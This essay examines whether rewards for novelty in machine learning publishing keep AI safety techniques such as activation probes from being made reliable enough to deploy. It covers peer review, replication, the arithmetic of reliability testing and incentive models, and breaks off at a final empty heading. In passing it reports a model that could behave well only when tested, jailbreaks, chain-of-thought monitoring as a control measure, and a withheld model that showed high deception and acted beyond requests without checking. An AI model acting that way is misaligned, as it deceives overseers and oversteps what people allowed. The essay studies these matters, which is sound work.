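# How rewards for novelty in research publishing affect which AI safety techniques get used

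## From research paper to working safeguard

AI safety techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and for noticing when they do not. Most start as research, when a small team tries an idea on a few models and publishes the results. Someone else, usually at a company that runs a model for the public, later decides whether to use the method. Researchers build careers by publishing something new, while a company needs a safeguard to work almost every time. This difference may be why many safety methods remain prototypes, which work in research but which nobody has yet shown to be dependable or affordable enough for use. The difference may also matter less than it seems, if companies take what they need or if most of the methods are not good enough.

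Suppose a team builds an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to catch requests for help with making weapons. The team tests it on 20 such requests, and it catches them all. That is a decent result for a paper, but a probe that misses one weapons request in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how often the probe would flag harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework questions.

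Medical AI has had this problem on a large scale. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which argues for publishing failed experiments, describes a 2021 review of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. The reviewers found 2,212 relevant studies, examined the 62 most promising closely, and judged that none of the models was clinically useful.

### How machine learning research gets published

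Most machine learning papers first appear as preprints, which authors post online before peer review. On arXiv, the main server, volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools. In October arXiv began to limit each person's submissions, starting at two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit.

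Machine learning researchers compete for places at conferences, which fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At NeurIPS, authors submit up to nine pages of anonymous text. About three reviewers, also anonymous, score the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall mark. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommends a decision. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code as supplementary material, but reviewers do not have to read it, so a paper can be accepted without anyone outside the team having run its code.

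Reviewers also have little time. They are unpaid, and some review only because the conference requires it of people who submit papers. *Position* (2025), a proposal for a conference track devoted to refutations, points out that even the most careful reviewers get just several weeks. ICML offers free registration to the top quarter of its reviewers and may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects the job, but neither measure compensates a reviewer for spending a week rerunning somebody's experiments.

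NeurIPS and ICLR accept about a quarter of submissions. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, or 27.4%, but authors withdrew more than 5,000 of those submissions before a decision. Among papers that reached a decision, the rate was about 39%.

The chairs of ICLR say that one function of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, since a paper's real impact may take years to show. But acceptance is a noisy signal. NeurIPS has twice given a sample of papers to two separate committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov,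 Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses a simulation fitted to ICLR's public ratings, and estimates that a paper in the top tenth had a one in eight chance of rejection in 2023 and a one in four chance in 2027, where "top" means only what many reviewers would agree on. Such odds give researchers a reason to write several papers instead of spending an extra year on one, whether or not reviewers favour novelty as such.

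Alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with whether a model's aims and behaviour match what people want, is also published outside conferences. Researchers post on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where readers comment and vote, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their own sites. These outlets are quick, have room for unfinished results and failed experiments, and do not require a referee's approval before publication. They also make it harder to attribute everything to conferences, because a researcher writing for a company's site does not need to satisfy an ICLR reviewer.

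### From first demonstration to deployment

A first demonstration shows that something can be done at all, usually in a few chosen settings. NeurIPS now has a category, "Concept & Feasibility", for papers whose idea is too big to validate all at once, and NeurIPS (2026) gives capsule networks as an example. The inventors of this type of neural network tested it in 2017 on tasks built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and deliberately left most other tasks and datasets for later, which is reasonable for a first demonstration. Judging by the funding statement that NeurIPS asks authors to write, support for this stage comes from government grants, private foundations, charities, company scholarships and donated computer chips.

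Then somebody should check the result by reproducing or replicating it. Reproduction means getting the same result from the original code and data, while replication means testing the same claim with a new experiment, ideally run by another team. To reproduce the probe result, a second team would run the original probe on the same 20 requests and count the catches. To replicate it, they would write new requests, train a new probe, perhaps on a different model, and see whether it still worked. A result can reproduce but fail to replicate, for instance if the original 20 requests all happened to contain the same giveaway phrase.

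By default, hardly anyone funds this work. Karl and colleagues argue that the field would gain a great deal from researchers re-implementing and comparing existing methods, but that such papers are rare because a new method is much more likely to be published. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and one person classified all the papers. The measure is also harsh, since a paper cannot cite a replication done after it appears.

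A method also has to beat a strong baseline, which is a simpler or older method used for comparison. For the probe, that might be a second language model that reads each request and answers yes or no. Researchers who propose a new method normally pay for this comparison out of their own budget, and they have little reason to spend weeks improving the baseline. Small wins can also be illusory. Karl and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle contests, which are public prediction competitions, that found the winner's margin was smaller than the noise in the scoring in several cases.

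The next problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a method was built on and the data it is used on. A probe trained on short English requests will have to work on long conversations, other languages, computer code and, before long, a new version of the model it reads. University researchers can use grant money to build tests for some of this. But the real traffic belongs to the company, so usually only the company can run and pay for the most realistic tests.

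Cost also becomes a concern at about this point, and computing power is only part of it. If 100 requests in a million concern weapons, and the probe catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and 99 out of every 100 alarms will be wrong. Somebody has to read those alarms, or the company will block 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. The company pays most of the cost of reducing false alarms and of deployment, which means using the method in training, testing or running a system that people rely on. These costs recur because the safeguard needs checking again whenever the model changes.

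In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. A company may deploy a method that no outsider has replicated and discover its faults in use. When a company's own researchers invent the method, the company pays for every step. Methods that start at a university or nonprofit are harder to fund. Grants cover the first demonstration and a company might cover the last steps, but neither grantmakers nor companies have an obvious reason to pay for the replication and hard comparisons in between.

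### How many tests are enough

Reliability is how often a method works across the conditions in which it will be used, including rare and hostile ones. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much testing is needed to establish reliability.

Let p be the true failure rate, here the share of weapons requests that the probe misses. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high failure rate. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

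p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests with no failure (n) | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the probe's perfect score shows only that it misses fewer than about 14% of requests like the ones in the test. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the probe misses once, the 1% bound takes 473 tests. Even 0.1% may be too high, because a safeguard that has to work in a million conversations a day would fail in a thousand of them at that rate.

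The same reasoning applies to the ten alignment papers. Finding no independent checks in ten papers is compatible with as many as a quarter of all such papers having them. (Navaie uses a slightly different formula and gets 27.8%.)

Even these numbers are too optimistic, because they assume that the tests are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases as real use. Twenty rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to twenty. The formula also no longer applies if a team tries several versions of a probe and publishes only the one with the best score. A probe that misses 14% of requests will catch all 20 test requests about one time in twenty, so a team that tries 14 equally bad versions has about an even chance of seeing at least one perfect score.

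Large samples can miss rare failures. If the probe never worked in one little-used language that accounts for one request in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 97% chance of containing none in that language.

Some failures stay hidden however many tests of the same kind are run. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only then, and Navaie points out that a pass could in that case be a symptom of the problem. Average failure rates can also mislead, because attackers do not pick requests at random. If one phrasing in a million gets past the probe, the average failure rate is very low, but it stops mattering once somebody finds that phrasing and posts it online for others to use.

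Other industries, including commercial aviation, have faced this limit. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, a figure Navaie offers as an analogy, not as a target for AI. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers therefore rely on redundancy and on analysis of how each part can fail. This approach is harder to apply to a language model because its possible inputs are practically unlimited and nobody has fully listed the ways it can fail.

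### New, true and usable

Arguments about research incentives often fail to separate three claims about a method: that it is new, that its reported results are true, and that it is usable. Novelty is what reviewers judge a paper to add to earlier work. Reviewers seem to take that judgement seriously. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) studied reviews of 182 ICLR submissions and found that reviewers tend to check the authors' claims against earlier papers for themselves.

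The chairs of ICLR describe two separate questions for a reviewer: whether convincing evidence backs the main claims, and whether the finding is "new, unexpected, and important". They call the first mostly objective, though they admit it can take a huge amount of work to settle, and the second entirely subjective. Neither question is about usability. The imaginary probe paper could pass on both counts, since the probe caught 20 out of 20 and nobody had tried it before. If another laboratory ran the same probe on 3,000 fresh requests, its paper would contain much less that was new, but a company deciding whether to install the probe would learn far more from it.

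How reliable a method has to be also depends on the checks around it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran software over the submissions to find references to papers that do not exist. The software raised a fair number of false alarms, for instance when authors cited a genuine paper but translated its title into English. ICLR used it anyway, but at least three people looked at every submission with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal.

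## The case that rewards for novelty leave safety methods unfinished

The argument that rewards for novelty leave safety methods unfinished has five links:

1. Reviewers prefer new methods to further tests of old ones.
2. Jobs, grants and promotions go to people whose papers get accepted.
3. Researchers therefore leave a method soon after its first demonstration.
4. Nobody else does the reliability work.
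5. Companies that want a safeguard find nothing ready to use.

The team behind the imaginary probe would publish its perfect score on 20 requests. The student who did most of the work would get a job partly because of that paper and start on a different kind of detector, since a second paper about the same probe would be harder to publish. Nobody would write the 3,000 fresh requests or count the false alarms. Even though everyone involved had behaved reasonably, a company that wanted to catch weapons requests two years later would find only a paper and some code for a model that nobody used any more.

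Each link could be false. Careers might depend on things other than novelty, particularly inside companies, and a company might do the reliability work itself. Companies could also find nothing ready to use because the methods are bad, so a shortage of usable safeguards is not evidence for the earlier links.

### Why a careful researcher would still move on

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first demonstration takes three months and a reliability study takes nine, and that reviewers accept 30% of the demonstrations and 15% of the reliability studies. A researcher who only does demonstrations submits four papers a year and gets 1.2 accepted on average. One who only does reliability studies submits 1.33 and gets 0.2 accepted, or one every five years, which is about as long as a PhD takes.

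Reviewers' taste explains only part of this sixfold gap. Reliability studies' lower acceptance rate accounts for a factor of two, and the extra time they take accounts for a factor of three. If reviewers accepted both kinds of paper 30% of the time, demonstrations would still produce three times as many publications, and reviewers would have to accept 90% of reliability studies to close the gap. So link 3 could hold even if link 1 were false, as long as careers depended on the number of papers. But the example treats all papers as equal, and one widely used reliability study might help a career more than several forgettable demonstrations.

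Researchers who work on AI for social impact describe much the same choice. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI systems for groups such as homeless people and mothers in rural areas. One said that a PhD student's peers can publish three papers a year, while a student trying to deploy a system may spend months on engineering with "no clear roadmap to getting a paper". Another recalled adding methodological improvements that "really were not that useful" because a conference would not otherwise accept a paper about fieldwork. These are people's own accounts of their careers, so they are better evidence that the pressure exists than of how many projects it stops.

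### A model in which nobody cuts corners on purpose

The invented researcher calculates which project pays better. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, showed that standards can fall even if nobody makes that calculation. They simulated 100 laboratories over a million rounds. The laboratories never cheat, but they differ in effort, which stands for how rigorous their methods are. Each round works as follows:

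1. A laboratory may start a study. Careful laboratories start fewer because rigorous work takes longer.
2. It picks a hypothesis. One in ten new hypotheses is true.
3. It tests the hypothesis and gets a positive or negative result. Laboratories that put in less effort are more likely to find support for something false.
4. It publishes a positive result and earns credit. It can never publish a negative result about a new hypothesis.
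5. One of the older laboratories closes. The most successful laboratory in a random sample of ten founds a replacement, which inherits its habits with small random changes.

If e is effort, the chance of starting a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). If W is power, the chance of detecting a hypothesis that is true, then the chance of finding support for a false one is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). The simulation begins with W at 0.8 and e at 75, and effort cannot fall below 1. Working through the formulas shows how large the advantage of low effort is:

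| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | Chance of supporting a false hypothesis | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. In 100 rounds, it makes eight true discoveries, compared with five for the most careful laboratory, but it also publishes 60 false ones.

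When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant in their simulation and let effort vary, average effort fell and false findings multiplied. Standards fell without any laboratory deciding to lower them, because laboratories that happened to inherit slightly sloppier habits published more and so had more successors.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of this process in 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated warnings from statisticians. That fits the model, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that large studies are expensive.

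### What happens when laboratories check each other

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still eventually fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. This happened under generous conditions for replication. Laboratories could publish every replication, for half the credit of a new finding. A laboratory whose finding was successfully replicated earned a 10% bonus, and one whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the paper had earned.

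This happens because replications catch only some of the false findings. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average than careless ones. But a few careless laboratories avoid getting caught by luck, and those have the most credit. In the model, the top laboratories start most of the new ones, so these careless laboratories spread their habits. The result therefore depends on how strongly a field favours its most productive members.

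Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) replicated the model in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. A programmer rebuilt it from the written description, without help from Smaldino or McElreath. Most results held, but the rebuild exposed a coding error in the runs where laboratories could change how often they replicated. In the corrected version, replication grows until it makes up nearly all research, then declines, while effort keeps falling. Replications become popular because a laboratory can publish them whatever the outcome, and careless ones take less time. So a field that rewards laboratories for the number of replications they publish could end up with many bad ones. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a formal correction, and their main conclusion did not change. The error had gone uncorrected for more than six years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an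 ordinary code review would have found it.

The pessimistic result also assumes that effort only slows a laboratory down. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) let effort also improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses. In one set of simulations, the least careful laboratories picked true hypotheses 1% of the time, and the share rose towards 25% with more effort. High standards could then survive the same pressure to publish, because careless laboratories picked worse hypotheses and had fewer positive results to publish. Low standards remained stable too, so a field's eventual standards depended partly on its initial ones. Replication alone still did not help, but combined with better hypotheses it was sometimes what allowed high standards to survive. Something similar could happen in safety research if careful testing of one probe taught a team how to build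 a better one, since reliability work would then lead to new papers.

These models are about false findings rather than unfinished prototypes. The probe did catch 20 out of 20 requests, so the paper could be entirely true and the probe still be useless to a company. The 2016 model supports the idea that careful work loses out when careers depend on output (links 2 and 3), but it doesn't include companies or products. Smaldino and McElreath also say that publication volume is rarely the only thing that decides a scientist's career, and that plenty of good science gets done.

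Pressure to publish also differs from a preference for novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a field in which AI makes papers easy to produce. Overloaded reviewers start to skim, which favours papers that merely look complete, so authors write more of them. Once this cycle takes hold, a small reform may fail, while a large one can have lasting effects even if it is temporary. Exploratory research, which is often the most novel kind, suffers in this model. If the model is right, pressure to publish could make papers both less reliable and less original. The paper describes a possible mechanism and does not predict what any particular conference will do.

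### Why the problem might be worse in safety

An ordinary machine learning paper shows that a system can do something, whereas a safety claim is usually that a system will not do something, even when people try to make it. Navaie argues that this difference changes what counts as good evidence. Navaie treats whether researchers measure average performance or the worst case as a separate question that also matters. A team might test its defence against the strongest attacks it can find but report only the attacks that failed. Another team might set out to show that a harmful behaviour is absent but report only an average over many attacks.

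Navaie argues that an emphasis on novelty and rapid publication rewards improvements in average performance and so undervalues preventing rare disasters. Suppose a team improves a safeguard from 99.9% reliable to 99.99%. If the safeguard has to work in a million conversations a day, daily failures would fall from 1,000 to 100, but a chart of average performance would show a gain of only 0.09 percentage points. By the 3/n rule, the team would also need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to support its claim. A team that raises a score from 80% to 90% needs only a few hundred test cases and has a much more impressive chart.

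Navaie adds that researchers get little reward for breaking published results. In AI security, though, breaking systems is a good way to get published. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that an attack paper has to show only one successful attack, perhaps against one version of one model, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. Every new model also gives attackers another target. Zhang thinks this leaves the field with many known weaknesses and few "usable and deployed protections".

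The measured imbalance between attack and defence papers is smaller than this suggests. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of surveys, since one survey of attacks cited 172 attack papers and only five defences. Defence papers outnumbered attack papers at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which would be odd if reviewers' preference for new attacks were crowding out defences.

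Reliability work might also be scarce because it is hard. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) summarises a talk by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. He said that serious failures are too rare to measure easily and that nobody has a recipe for reliability, whereas capabilities improve predictably with more data and computing power. At the same event, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton reported that the accuracy of AI agents had risen steadily over recent generations while their reliability had stayed nearly flat. Companies have strong commercial reasons to want reliable agents, whatever conference reviewers think, so I would expect faster progress if incentives were the only obstacle.

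### The case for publishing failures

If reviewers reject papers about methods that did not work, a company reading the literature gets a misleadingly good impression of how well methods work. Karl and colleagues want machine learning researchers to publish more negative results. They distinguish between finding that a new method does no better than existing ones and finding that an established method performs worse than people expected.

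Publishing failed inventions would mainly save effort, because many groups work on similar problems and, without a record of failures, are likely to spend money and computing power repeating each other's mistakes. Karl and colleagues also think the current system makes researchers cautious, because someone who has to publish regularly will avoid ideas that might fail. However, they criticize the reward for better benchmark scores, which is slightly different from a reward for novelty. They say reviewers use these scores as a convenient stand-in for a paper's worth, so a new method that scores worse than an old one is hard to publish however original it is.

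Negative results about established methods have sometimes led to important advances. In 1994, researchers showed why an early type of neural network had trouble learning from long sequences, and a 1997 design addressed that weakness. The discovery that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier started a field of research on making networks more robust.

An obvious objection is that a failure may only mean that the researchers made a coding mistake or chose bad settings. Karl and colleagues reply that lucky settings and carefully chosen datasets can also produce successes. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a single failure does not show that something is impossible in the way that a single success shows it is possible.

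If someone claims that a safeguard holds against every attack of a certain kind, one well-documented failure refutes the claim, while one success is little evidence for it. Negative results about existing methods should therefore be especially valuable in safety research. Karl and colleagues acknowledge that journals and conferences already publish such results more often than reports of failed inventions, which weakens the case that these venues suppress what companies most need to know.

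### Who makes the whole argument

None of these authors makes the full argument about AI safety. Karl and colleagues cover reviewers' preferences and the shortage of work that retests existing methods, and complain more generally that research has lost touch with applications. Navaie covers the rewards for novelty and the lack of independent checks, but does not argue that these leave companies with nothing to use. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 forum post, applies a selection argument to alignment, claiming that the field rewards easily measured progress and so drifts towards easy problems. That claim is about what people choose to work on, not whether they finish it.

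Zhang comes closest to making this case, by linking novelty and publication to a shortage of deployed protections. But Zhang argues that work on attacks crowds out work on defences, and the sample covers AI security and largely excludes safety and alignment. Zhang also concedes that companies may use defences they never publish, in which case the shortage would be smaller than it appears.

Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI for social causes, and cite an earlier finding that 72% of such projects never leave research and development. The partners in these projects are often charities, hospitals and public agencies, which may have no staff who can turn a prototype into a working system. A large AI company has many engineers who can do this, so link 5 is harder to establish for AI safety than for social projects.

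Some direct evidence also counts against link 5. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement on what safety researchers should work on, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and calls for stronger incentives for developers to use them. At the Seoul workshop, Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI discussed jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Pelrine said that for models whose developers keep the weights private, the remaining problem is now less about scientific breakthroughs than about good engineering and wide adoption. The need for wide adoption suggests that some usable methods already exist. The engineering is more ambiguous evidence, because it could include the unglamorous reliability work that, according to link 4, nobody does.

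## Two rival explanations: company needs and methods that do not work

Its inventors' career rewards are only one possible reason the imaginary weapons probe might never reach a product. The company may not have needed it, or it may not have worked well enough. People who hold either view can agree that reviewers like new ideas, but they don't think this decides which safety methods companies use.

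On the company-needs view, a company adopts a method that is cheap, fits the way it already trains and runs its models, and improves or protects the product. The company will pay for the reliability work on such a method itself, so it hardly matters that university researchers don't want to do it. On the merits view, most prototypes stay prototypes because they lose to other methods in fair tests, which is to be expected in a young field.

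### What a company gains from a safety method

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpreting what happens inside a model, 10 about robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 about testing models for dangerous properties. The remaining 11 covered seven other areas.

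To explain this pattern, Delaney and colleagues considered three things a company might gain from safety research: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, offers all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers, less likely to produce illegal content, and much better at doing what people ask. Debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue and a human picks the winner, offered almost none of these benefits in 2024 because it was too undeveloped to help with products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF because the benefits would come sooner and were more certain.

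Interpretability fits this account less well. It made up about a quarter of the papers, although its commercial benefits were indirect and most customers would never notice progress in it. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest the company's history and values might explain this better than general commercial incentives. So companies sometimes research methods they don't obviously need, though researching a method is much cheaper than deploying it.

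The study is now more useful as history than as a description of what companies do. It found no company papers on "control", which means limiting the damage that a model could do even if it were trying to misbehave, but control was not among the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting. Two years later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced something close to control: more monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that they write out before answering. OpenAI's stated reasons were a security incident involving Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models) and early evidence that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. On the company-needs view, a method normally gets little attention until a company has a problem that it might solve.

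### What companies publish and what they keep to themselves

Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared companies with universities on a larger scale in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They gathered 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. Using a language model to help, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383.

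Companies published fewer papers than universities, but a larger share of them were about safety (16% against 12%, with papers by authors from several institutions split between those institutions). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. So companies also develop safety methods, rather than only adopting ones that academics invent.

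Strauss and colleagues also found that company research had shifted towards work done before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing, while attention to problems such as bias had faded. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas of deployment that the researchers consider high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

The breakdown of those papers fits the company-needs view quite well. Universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as companies overall. On medical uses they led by 53 to nine, and on misinformation by 53 to eight. But on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, they led by only 28 to 24. The counts are small and come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

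Work before release includes training methods such as RLHF, so it would be misleading to describe the shift towards it as a retreat from practical matters. Strauss and colleagues credit applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Their data understates this influence because it lacks the main version of OpenAI's best-known RLHF paper, which had about 13,000 citations.

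The gaps in what companies publish may matter more. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as widely deployed, yet only four papers in their collection addressed moderation and filtering. Anyone who judged the state of safeguards from the literature would therefore miss some of the most common ones. The lack of papers could mean that companies do careful reliability work on their filters and keep it private, or that they do very little.

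Companies have reasons for secrecy, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Publishing the details of a defence may help attackers, rivals can copy useful results, and writing a paper takes time. Strauss and colleagues are more suspicious, and argue that companies avoid publicising harms from their own products because the findings could put off customers or help people sue. They also think a tradition of worrying about existential risk has drawn researchers towards hypothetical dangers in the model itself and away from everyday harm.

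University researchers would still lack companies' records of real use even if conferences accepted every reliability study. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers controlled access to these records, which would address a cause of unfinished methods unrelated to novelty.

### A model of who pays for safety

The company-needs view assumes that companies will pay for reliability when it is worth their while. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out when that is. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency's reputation suffers. The players act in this order:

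1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

A firm's cost of producing one unit is then

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the provider's contribution because general safety data is less useful to a travel agency than data about bookings. b measures how much avoidable accidents cost the firm, β measures how quickly those accidents decline as data accumulates, and a is the cost that more data can't remove.

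If each piece of data costs the firm λ, and A measures how strongly its profits respond to its costs, the firm aims for a total of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and adds only what the provider has not already supplied. When β is 1, this simplifies to the square root of bA/λ. If accidents become four times as expensive, the firm aims for twice as much safety data, which halves the number of avoidable accidents. It then stops, even though more data would prevent more accidents, because the next piece would cost more than it saved.

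Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five firms, β at 1, and products halfway between unrelated and identical, each firm aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

The provider, by contrast, invests too little in safety training, because the training helps every firm but the provider's fees recover only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat subscription, bargaining gives it half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5, it will collect only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding their own. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each of them bargains separately. In this model, a legal minimum for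 safety never reduces total investment, although a very strict one could lead firms to give up the chatbot or drive the provider out of the market.

An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic most resembles the provider in Tsoy's model, so the model only partly supports the idea that such companies will do enough reliability work themselves. The model does not include researchers, but a ready-to-use method would presumably make safety cheaper, which means a lower λ. With β at 1, cutting the cost by three quarters would double the amount of safety data that a firm wants. Company needs could therefore decide which methods get used, while unfinished research keeps the cost of safety high.

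The main limitation here is that Tsoy considers only fairly minor errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The minor errors happen often enough for a company to count them and compare their cost with the cost of prevention. By contrast, an AI may never help anyone make a weapon, and if one does, most of the victims will not be customers. A company that followed Tsoy's model would probably finish its filter for rude replies long before it finished the weapons probe.

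### When a company's own tests decide

Companies do sometimes accept a large cost because of a safety test. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to do more than people had asked without checking with them.

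The decision set OpenAI back commercially. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned an October release and intended the model for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. The setback was at least short, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a later version of Astra and has a section on one kind of deception, appeared seven weeks later.

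OpenAI chose the tests, ran them on its own model and acted on the result without any conference reviewer taking part, as the company-needs view would predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes similar checks at each stage: isolating models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring their behaviour when staff use them, and guarding against misuse once the public uses them.

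But OpenAI was deciding whether to release a model, not whether to adopt a safety technique. The episode shows that test results influence the company's decisions, which gives it a reason to make the tests dependable. It also shows that the company's training methods had not made this model honest enough. Supporters of the novelty argument could say this is because better methods exist only as prototypes that nobody has finished, while supporters of the merits view could say nobody yet knows how to make a model honest enough.

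Needs also differ between companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on models over safety concerns in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough for it to carry on. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision about GPT-6.1 but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. Delaney and colleagues (2024) raised a related worry, that companies have an incentive to write safety tests that are easy to pass. OpenAI's test was evidently hard enough for one of its own models to fail, which is some evidence against that worry in this case.

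### Methods that fail on their merits

According to the merits view, many techniques go unused because most ideas fail. If only one in 20 newly demonstrated techniques could ever become a dependable safeguard, the other 19 would remain prototypes even if every researcher had perfect incentives.

First demonstrations also tend to make a method look better than it is, because its inventors choose the settings. A fair test uses data the team did not see during development, compares the method with a strong baseline, and counts the cost of running it. The weapons probe might catch 97% of requests in such a test, while a second language model that reads each request catches 99% and raises fewer false alarms. Unless the probe were much cheaper to run, the company would be right to ignore it. Such comparisons are relevant to a prominent real method, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split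 a model's internal states into features that people might interpret.

A fair comparison is harder to define when one method is much older. If a student spent three months on the probe and the company spent three years improving the alternative, a narrow loss for the probe is weak evidence of how good it could become. A better comparison would give both methods similar effort. If the probe still lost, that would support the merits view, but if it won after another year of work that no researcher had a reason to do, that would support the novelty argument.

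The novelty explanation can also overlap with the explanation that the methods do not work. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, pressure to publish filled the literature with false findings, so bad rewards might also produce bad methods. If those cases also counted as evidence for the novelty explanation, almost any result would confirm it. It is easier to test the narrower claim that rewards for novelty kept researchers from finishing some methods that would have been dependable.

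### When searching beats refining

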